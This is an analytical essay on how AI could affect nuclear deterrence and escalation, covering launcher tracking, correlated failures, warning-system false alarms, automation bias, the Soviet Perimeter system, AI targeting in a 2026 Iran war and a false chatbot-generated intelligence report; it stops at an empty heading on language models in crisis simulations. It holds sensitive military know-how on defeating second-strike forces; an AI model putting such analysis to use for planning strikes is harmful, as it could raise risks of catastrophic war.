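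Some Chinese articles claim that an AI-based system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%, according to an analysis by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence think tank, cited in Asia Times. Black and Kaushal say that such a system would need layers of connected sensors, and that the articles do not show that China has developed and tested enough of them. Even if each of ten submarines independently had only a 5% chance of surviving, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one survived. Horowitz (2026), who testified to a US congressional commission about China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" surveillance programme, called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

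AI can help hide nuclear forces as well as find them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the strategist Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. Targets can also deceive the AI used to find them. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats to AI analysis of satellite images and cites research on patterned patches that camouflage objects from aerial detection.

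A very sudden AI breakthrough might not leave enough time to build many of these countermeasures. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that extremely fast progress "could really change the calculus". Netting and decoy trucks are an exception, since a country can make them without advanced AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that the attacker could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

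### One hundred launchers

How certain an attacker can be of destroying every launcher depends on whether its failures are independent or correlated. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its rival would destroy each one with probability 0.911, independently of the others. On average, 8.9 launchers would survive, and the chance that none would survive is 0.911¹⁰⁰, or about 0.009%.

Now suppose that the rival relies on a single AI tracking system. It works 90% of the time, and each launcher is then destroyed with probability 0.99. The other 10% of the time it fails, perhaps because of a new kind of decoy, and the probability drops to 0.2 for every launcher. The average probability is still 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.911, so the average number of survivors is the same. But the chance that none survives is now 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about 33%.

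| | Independent failures | One shared tracking system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Chance that none survives | 0.009% | 33% |
| Chance that at least 5 survive | 95% | 10% |
| Chance that at least 50 survive | almost zero | 10% |

A method that uses only the average number of survivors, as Canavan's does, would rate the two situations as equally stable. But with independent failures, the defender could be almost certain of keeping a few launchers. Against the shared system, it has one chance in three of losing them all, and it cannot know in advance whether the system would work.

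The attacker has one chance in three of complete success, but also one chance in ten of facing about 80 surviving launchers. A careful government would still be deterred, but one that doesn't know its system can fail as a whole might not be. It would expect about one launcher to survive and put the chance of more than three surviving at only 2%, so it might trust its missile defences to stop any retaliation.

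Past success would not be good evidence that the system is safe to rely on. A system with a 10% chance of failing on each use would still have a 12% chance of working 20 times in a row. An attacker also cannot rehearse a strike on every launcher at once, and the defender may keep its best decoys hidden until a war. Even if tracking improved so much that the system never missed a launcher while it was working, a 10% chance of failure would keep the chance of destroying all 100 launchers to no more than about 90%.

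*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists three main factors that determine nuclear risk: the role of humans, whether AI favours attack or defence, and the danger of AI becoming a single point of failure. Fixing a single point of failure could make a first strike more tempting. If an attacker relies on one tracking system that works 90% of the time, and would face about 80 launchers if it failed, adding a second, independent system with the same reliability would cut the chance of facing those launchers from 10% to 1%.

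### Acting on a feared breakthrough

According to Kent and colleagues, first-strike stability depends on whether each superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first. A state can therefore come to feel less secure even if its rival has discovered nothing. The state also cannot take its rival's silence as reassurance, because a rival that had learned to track its launchers would have good reason to keep quiet so that the state didn't change its methods.

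Suppose the state with 100 launchers thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival secretly has the shared tracking system, and that otherwise the rival could destroy only 20% of the launchers. It would put its chance of losing every launcher at about 3%, up from practically zero. Building 200 more would cut this to about 0.4%. But if the secret system does not exist, 240 launchers would now survive the rival's attack instead of 80, and the rival may respond with a build-up of its own.

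The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes an arms race in which states build more nuclear weapons to offset improvements in tracking. It reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) suggests other ways to manage the vulnerability of nuclear forces, including better defences and negotiations to keep second-strike forces viable.

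China's recent nuclear expansion shows why adding weapons may not bring security. China has built three large fields of missile silos, which researchers outside government found in commercial satellite images. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, simulated an American attack on the silos and concluded that China should not currently expect any to survive. This fits Kent and colleagues' 1988 point that how a state bases its weapons matters more than how many it has.

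A worried state could also move its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis. This would make them harder to hit, but the rival might mistake the move for preparation to attack. A government that expected a rival's future AI to leave it defenceless might even consider war to stop that AI from being built. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this danger among the catastrophic risks of an AI race.

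A government can adopt a policy of launching on warning faster and more cheaply than it can build new forces. Pimpale expects governments to rely on it more if they come to believe that AI may weaken their deterrents, well before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors. A state that launches on warning doesn't need its missiles to survive an attack, but its leaders may have only minutes to decide whether the attack is real.

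## Could AI errors in warning and advice lead to nuclear use?

A leader who has minutes to decide whether an attack is real depends on sensor data and on advisers' beliefs about the enemy. AI can introduce errors into either. There is no public evidence that any country uses a large AI model in its nuclear warning system, so for now errors are more likely to come from a model that an analyst or planner uses elsewhere.

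### What is publicly known in 2026

Simple forms of AI have been part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that use fixed rules to recognise a missile launch and work out its path, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Planners have preferred software that always gives the same output for the same input, because they can inspect and predict its reasoning.

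Newer tools mostly combine data or clean it up. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, has a program called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 sensors, much of which used to sit in separate systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Some planned uses are further from any launch decision. According to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, the US Air Force wants an AI interface to help maintain its ageing missiles, because the data is scattered across 60 disconnected systems.

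Experts disagree about how fast AI is being integrated into NC3. In September 2025 the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Mishra and Reiner wrote in the same month that integration was gaining momentum. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since Mishra and Reiner count rule-based software as AI. Their evidence of momentum is also mostly a change in official language, which is better evidence of intentions than of what has been installed. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI directly, while US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions.

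In the most recent assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon, although some work continues, for example on protecting NC3 from hackers. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because plans and intelligence also shape nuclear decisions.

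In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that could blur the line further. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that it should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst for a decision, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows. The request concerns missile threats in general, not NC3, but a nuclear warning centre could obviously use the same picture.

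### From sensor to leader

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Software turns the readings into tracks, and officers judge whether the tracks are real. Senior commanders then brief the leader, who also has intelligence about the enemy's intentions and a set of options that planners prepared. Militaries could use a large model in most of these stages.

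| Stage | What a large model might do | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Little, since simpler software already does this | |
| Combining the data | Match radar tracks with images and written reports | Present one false reading as several |
| Judging the warning | Summarise the evidence for officers | Leave out a reason for doubt |
| Estimating intentions | Search, translate and draft intelligence | Misread or invent a sign of attack |
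| Preparing options | Draft and compare plans | Omit a cautious option |
| Briefing the leader | Answer an adviser's questions | Sound certain without good evidence |

Much of the work on intentions and options happens outside NC3. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into them. Leaders may not know that a model has shaped what they are reading. He therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, but everyone who summarised the assessment for a more senior reader would have to include the disclosure.

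In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

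Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that this incident could have led to human extinction. But that assumes several further steps between boarding a ship and a nuclear exchange. The account also relies on four anonymous sources, and it is unclear how much of the mistake was the chatbot's and how much the analyst's. Still, the account shows an AI error passing from one analyst into military preparations against a nuclear-armed state, entirely outside NC3. People caught this error before anyone boarded the ship, but they would have much less time to catch one in a missile warning.

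### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a system checks for an attack once an hour. It detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months. Let q be the chance of an attack in a given hour before any alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

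dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

If q is one in a million, we would expect about one real attack and 100 false alarms in a million hours, so an alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of attack. If a severe crisis raised q to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same equipment would mean a 91% chance.

A second alarm helps enormously if its errors are independent of the first.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms that share every error |
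|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | over 99.99% | 91% |

Complete independence is hard to achieve. If 10% of the false alarms came from a weakness that both systems shared, two alarms in peacetime would mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 99%. If 1% did, the chance would be about 49%. The same common-cause problem limits the value of backups, and it matters for software such as DIU's, which is meant to merge many sources. Satellites and radars can check each other because they work differently. But if one model interprets both, a single mistake in the model may look like agreement between them.

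The calculation also shows why errors outside the warning system matter. Suppose a model wrongly convinces intelligence analysts that an enemy is preparing to attack, and they raise their estimate of q from one in a million to one in 1,000. If an ordinary false alarm then arrives, the leader will think an attack is 91% likely when the right figure is 1%, even though the sensors are no worse than before.

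A confidence score can hide this problem. A score of 91% might be based on the sensor readings alone, or on the readings and the crisis together. An adviser who doesn't know which it is could count the crisis twice.

A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because each side is moving forces, jamming radars and perhaps firing conventional missiles. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to one in 1,000, the 91% would fall to about 50%. Warning centres can measure their false-alarm rate in peacetime, but they have little data from crises, when the rate matters most.

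### Two Soviet warnings in 1983

The Soviet Union experienced both kinds of error within a few months. On 26 September 1983, its early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and did not report a real attack to his superiors. He later explained that he expected a first strike to involve far more than the five missiles the system had reported, and that ground radars had not confirmed them. In terms of the calculation, he started from a low estimate of q for such a small attack and looked for a second, independent alarm.

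Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. The leaders might also have waited to see whether radar confirmed the attack, as Petrov did. His case shows that a person can correct a warning system's error, but one case isn't enough to tell how often people would do so.

The other error was in Soviet estimates of American intentions. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness, so its results were biased. Those results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. If Petrov's false alarm had come during that exercise,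 his superiors would have had more reason to believe it.

VRYAN was far simpler than a modern language model, and its main fault was the data its users chose. A government could bias a large model in the same way by giving it only alarming reports. The model could also write a fluent explanation of its conclusion, which might make the bias harder to notice.

### Whether people catch the mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had learned to trust the Patriot system. Experiments suggest that people accept a machine's output even when they can see that it may be wrong.

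In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

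In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a larger experiment with a military theme. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, with advice attributed to either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

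A short introduction to AI might therefore make officers too trusting. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so something else about those people may explain the pattern. Neither experiment tested nuclear warning officers, who train for years and know how much is at stake. They also face far more stress and have less time than the participants, which Shanahan expects to make automation bias worse.

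Automation bias weakens the human check on false alarms. Suppose an officer reviews each peacetime alarm and confirms every real attack. If the officer also rejects 90% of false alarms, the chance that a confirmed alarm is a real attack is 9%, up from 1% before review. If the officer instead accepts 65% of false alarms, the rate at which the students accepted bad advice, the chance is only about 1.5%. A leader who hears that a trained officer has confirmed the computer's alarm would then have little more evidence of an attack than the alarm alone provided.

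### Scarce data and deliberate deception

There has never been a large nuclear attack, so developers have no real examples to train a model on. They can use missile tests, conventional wars and simulations instead. DIU lists the ability to generate synthetic data as an advantage for companies that apply. But a simulated attack reflects what its designers expect an enemy to do, and a real enemy would try to do something else. Agahi notes that a model may also lack the political context that makes a launch look like a test or a threat.

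An enemy could also feed a system false data or hide real launches from it. Shanahan warns of faked audio or video of leaders, and of disinformation that language models tailor to distort the signs analysts watch for. A third party could try to start a war between two others. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which 11% to 21% of groups with a secret way to hack their opponent's NC3 launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. That range is hard to interpret without the rate for groups that lacked this advantage, but many players chose to use the hack.

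### The case for better machines

People make mistakes too, and they can't read all the data that modern sensors collect. Agahi argues that AI could help, for example by comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or by flagging unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Detecting faulty sensors would address a known problem, since equipment failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

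The benefit could be large. If better software cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to one in 100,000 hours, the system would raise a false alarm about once every 11 years, and the chance that a peacetime alarm signaled a real attack would rise from 1% to 9%. But officers would find the remaining false alarms harder to dismiss, because they would have less practice doubting the system and better reasons to believe it.

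Faster recognition of a missile may also give a leader more time to check the warning. Whether this helps depends on how the leader uses that time. A government could wait for another sensor to confirm the attack, or it could launch sooner.

A narrow tool that detects faulty sensors seems worth using, because engineers can test it on real faults and a person can check what it flags. The case is weaker for a large model that combines all the warning data into a single verdict, because nobody can test it on a real attack and it may remove the independence that makes a second alarm valuable.

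### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, did more than warn of an attack. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it would check whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If it had no link, it would treat the leaders as dead and transfer launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

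*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. It could also have made a false alarm less dangerous, since a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. And because Perimeter waited for an actual explosion, a satellite error like the one Petrov saw could not have triggered it. But an accident that set off a Soviet weapon and cut the communications link at the same time might have met both conditions.

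The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president too little time to respond. Submarines also address this problem, since they can fire after the enemy's missiles land.

### Are automated threats more believable?

A state could also use automation to win a confrontation it started. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same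 way, and tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. This first warning did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

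Among the 800 members of the public in the first experiment, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points more than the ordinary nuclear threat. It also made people more reluctant to defy Russia, with about 20% strongly opposed to doing so, compared with 11% for the ordinary threat. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

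The third experiment tested 117 members of the British Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, so automation did not make the threat more credible. Even so, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

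None of these effects appeared in all three experiments, so Schwartz and Horowitz's 2026 summary, that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, is too simple. The politicians' answers deserve the most weight because politicians are closer to real decisions, and the effect on them was modest. The scenario also removed a major difficulty by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that it could not secretly turn its system off, and a government that could do so would still be able to back down.

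### Would any state hand over the launch decision?

There are good reasons to think no state will automate nuclear launch. A leader who does so gives up the chance to change course and makes the country's survival depend on the warning system. If the machine in the Estonia scenario had the false-alarm rate used above, one in 10,000 each hour, it would have about a 7% chance of launching by mistake during a 30-day crisis. Even Perimeter kept an officer in the bunker. Nearly all the scholars whom Schwartz and Horowitz review, including those optimistic about AI, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control.

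The incentive is strongest for a state that fears losing its leaders and most of its weapons in a first strike. Such a state might build a system like Perimeter with fewer people involved, and might keep it secret until a crisis. The survey results add only a weak reason to build one, since the automated threat also made the public more afraid of an accident, and explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, increased support for military spending.

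## How could AI failures make a conventional war escalate?

Armed forces mostly use large AI models for conventional work, such as sorting intelligence, planning operations and choosing targets. A failure in this work could escalate a war in four ways. It could cause an unintended attack that the victim believes is deliberate. Automated forces could react to each other before leaders can step in. A strike could hit equipment that also serves nuclear forces. Commanders could overestimate their chances and start or prolong a war they can't win.

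### Military use of AI in 2026

In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States relied on the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

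The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports 13,000 targets in 38 days, and says Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Scharre and Depp say AI mainly supported intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, so the models did not control weapons directly.

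Until this year, Maven's language features ran only on Anthropic's models. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", so a flaw in one model could have reached every user. After a contract dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months. The Pentagon therefore had to plan for new models, with unfamiliar weaknesses, in the middle of a war. In June a Pentagon official said that the military had also used Grok, a model from xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Dunya News' *Pentagon used Elon Musk's Grok AI to fire missiles at Iran* (2026).

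Far more people use GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that offers commercial chatbots for office work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel have tried it, and that about half a million use generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher official figure. The Pentagon also plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as these tools become normal in office and combat systems, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed.

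### What keeps a conventional war limited

Analysts of conventional stability ask whether either side would gain by attacking first or by widening the fight. The advantage of striking first works much as it does with nuclear weapons, and reliance on AI could increase it. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists data centres, cables and satellites among the parts of a military AI system that an enemy could attack. If neither side can fight well without them, each has more to gain by striking the other's first.

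Speed matters because leaders need time to find out what happened and to talk to each other. They also need time to send signals, such as moving ships as a warning or holding back forces to show restraint, and the other side needs time to understand them.

Wars also stay limited because both sides recognise certain thresholds. Schelling described a threshold as something that separates a new activity from more of the same. A country that has only been sinking enemy warships crosses one when it bombs the port they sailed from. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes escalation as a series of reactions, with each government responding to the threshold it thinks the other has crossed. Governments have little practice judging how serious it is to corrupt the data in an enemy's targeting system, so the two sides may judge it differently.

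### An accident that looks deliberate

Suppose a targeting system labels a neutral country's patrol ship as an enemy vessel, a reviewer accepts the label, and a missile kills 30 sailors. The neutral country knows only that a missile hit its ship. The attacker will call it an error, but it would probably say the same after a deliberate attack. The attacker may not know the cause either. Kunertova points out that foreign interference in a complex AI system can be hard to distinguish from a malfunction, so the attacker might wrongly blame a third country's hackers.

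Finding the real explanation for a strike can take a long time. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. Eleven days after the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had found the United States responsible. By late November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

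It is unclear how much AI contributed to the strike on the Minab school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the tool the analyst used was not linked to the official target database, which still listed the site as a naval facility. According to a CNN investigation summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), officials had for the sake of "expediency" ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and a school is neither. The main faults seem to have been old data and skipped checks, though AI may have contributed indirectly by letting the military attack so many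 targets so quickly.

If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but allowed ten times as many strikes a day, there would be five times as many mistakes each day. A campaign against a fixed list of targets would still have fewer mistakes in total, but they would come closer together. The attacker would have less time to explain each one, and the victim might be less likely to believe that they were all accidents.

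Countries hit by mistaken attacks have reacted in different ways. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Iran called the attack deliberate, but about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. The mistaken bombing of London in 1940, by contrast, helped bring on the Blitz. Neither case involved AI, and the closest AI case is the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026, which officials caught in time.

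### Forces that react to each other

Two navies might give their drones and air defences standing permission to return fire. If one system fired by mistake, the other would answer, and the exchange could grow before commanders knew about it. In a simple model, each reply is r times as large as the attack it answers, so the nth reply to an opening salvo of x missiles contains x × rⁿ missiles. The table uses x = 10.

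| Size of each reply | After 5 replies | After 10 replies | After 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the attack | 3 | 1 | almost none |
| Equal to the attack | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 times the attack | 25 | 62 | 383 |

Each side may intend only to match the other's attacks, but if both overestimate those attacks by 20%, they can still end up in the bottom row. Leaders would have almost three weeks to notice that the attacks were growing and telephone each other if the sides replied once a day, but only 20 minutes if they replied once a minute.

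CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of "flash wars", in which automated forces escalate a war on their own. The term recalls the flash crash of 2010. There is no public record of two automated forces doing this, so the best evidence comes from wargames, in which people act out a conflict.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND describe a wargame in which the fictional forces included both people and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their forces' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which is risky because the threat is convincing only if people have given up some control. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

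The study was exploratory, and the players had to imagine how future weapons would behave. It shows that experienced people can find a plausible route to unwanted escalation, but not how likely that route is. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), from a second RAND project, put autonomous combat vehicles into a commercial tabletop game. It examined how the vehicles would perform in small battles, so it has little bearing on how a war spreads.

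Armed forces could try to reduce the danger by using AI only for tactical decisions, such as which drone to intercept. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that this would do little to limit the strategic effects, because machine prediction and human judgment tend to blur together, and even a small clash can have large consequences when governments are watching each other closely. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the 1940 case, in which one bombing error affected the strategy of two countries.

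### Targets with two roles

Some military equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. A radar may direct fighter aircraft and also warn of nuclear attack, and a satellite may carry orders to both tank units and missile crews.

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union could threaten Soviet nuclear forces without anyone intending it. NATO would have to attack Soviet air defences to protect its aircraft, and those defences included radars that helped guard against nuclear bombers. It would also hunt Soviet submarines to protect its shipping, and some of them might be carrying nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could have mistaken these losses for the start of a disarming strike.

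Acton extended the argument to modern command systems in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American early-warning satellites, for example, can also detect conventional missiles and help defences to shoot them down. An enemy firing conventional missiles would therefore have an ordinary military reason to disable the satellites. If it did so, the United States would lose part of its nuclear warning system and could not be sure why the enemy had attacked it.

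An AI failure could add to this danger by hiding a target's nuclear role. A planning model might rank a command post highly because it directs enemy aircraft, but be unable to search the database showing that it also relays nuclear orders. The 2019 note about the Minab school was missed in this way. Suppose that 2% of the 1,000 targets planned for the first day have an unrecorded nuclear role, and that reviewers catch 90% of those. Two strikes would still hit nuclear systems by mistake. A well-designed model could also reduce the risk by searching old files for signs of a nuclear role, which people seldom have time to do.

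Posen and Acton reasoned from war plans and the design of equipment, since no nuclear power has responded to such a strike with nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine is mildly reassuring, because Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon when Ukraine attacked its dual-role bombers in 2025. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the 2026 roundtable, notes that new weapons have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in that war. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so waiting was less risky for it than it might be for a state with fewer weapons.

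### Commanders who overrate their chances

A government that expects a quick victory is more likely to start a war or refuse a compromise. If its forces then do badly, it may widen the war to rescue the original plan. *Automating the OODA loop* argues that AI predictions tend to get worse where data is scarce, and there is very little data on wars between major powers.

AI can also mislead commanders by producing more plans to choose from. Suppose every plan has a true 50% chance of success, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If staff choose the plan with the highest estimate out of three, that estimate will average about 58%. If they choose from 20, it will average about 69%. The commander would see much better odds even though none of the plans had improved.

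Leaders overrated their success in the Iran war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department had underestimated how long wars would last.

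But nobody has published a model's forecast of a quick victory, so this is better evidence that leaders measured the wrong thing than that an AI assessment was faulty. The United States also struggled to turn superior firepower into victory in Vietnam and Afghanistan, long before Maven. And because Iran has no nuclear weapons, the war could not show what a nuclear-armed government would do if AI had led it to expect a victory that did not come.

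### When the loss is only a machine

Governments often tolerate attacks on uncrewed systems. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

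Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern with a set of nearly identical wargames. National security professionals planned responses to the shooting down of an American aircraft, which was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Lin-Greenberg reported in War on the Rocks that players escalated less in the drone games. Survey experiments with military officers supported the finding. Lin-Greenberg argues that this is because losing a drone causes less anger and gives leaders less reason to weaken the attacker's forces.

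This is the strongest experimental evidence on any of the four paths, but it covers only some accidents. The restraint depends on what the attack destroyed. If a faulty AI system sinks a crewed ship and kills sailors, their government has no similar reason to hold back. Experts at the workshop for Kunertova's study discussed a hypothetical mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. Kunertova concluded that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties matter more for escalation than whether the attacker used AI.

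Cheap drones may also make incidents more common, because leaders risk less by sending them. If a drone incident were one-fifth as likely to escalate as one involving a crewed aircraft, but ten times as frequent, the overall risk of escalation would double.

### Control and planning for defeat

Armed forces also have good reason to avoid weapons they can't control, because these may attack their own side. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, American commanders quickly restricted when the batteries could fire. A government worried about machine-speed exchanges of fire can likewise require a person to approve each shot.

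Competition may weaken this caution. Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate some authority in advance to avoid paralysis when time is short. CSIS reports that in the contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted to remove a term that barred the use of Anthropic's models in fully autonomous lethal weapons, though this does not show that it planned to build them. The argument from control is also much less convincing for software that only gives advice, because a commander can refuse to deploy an unreliable drone but may never find out that a model left a warning out of a summary.

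A RAND study of technology and deterrence found that when a single technology contributes to a failure of deterrence, it usually enables the failure rather than causing it. The risk was greatest when several technologies combined to worsen familiar sources of conflict. An AI error is therefore most dangerous when two governments already expect war.

For decades, nuclear-armed states have planned for sudden conventional defeat. If an AI-dependent force collapsed because its software failed, its government would face a situation that planners have considered, and it would probably have reserves and older methods to fall back on. In autumn 2022, after Russian forces suffered serious setbacks in Ukraine, the US government worried that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon, but Russia did not.

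How reassuring this is depends on what the plans contain. During the Cold War, NATO's plans included using nuclear weapons first if its conventional defence was failing.

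## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

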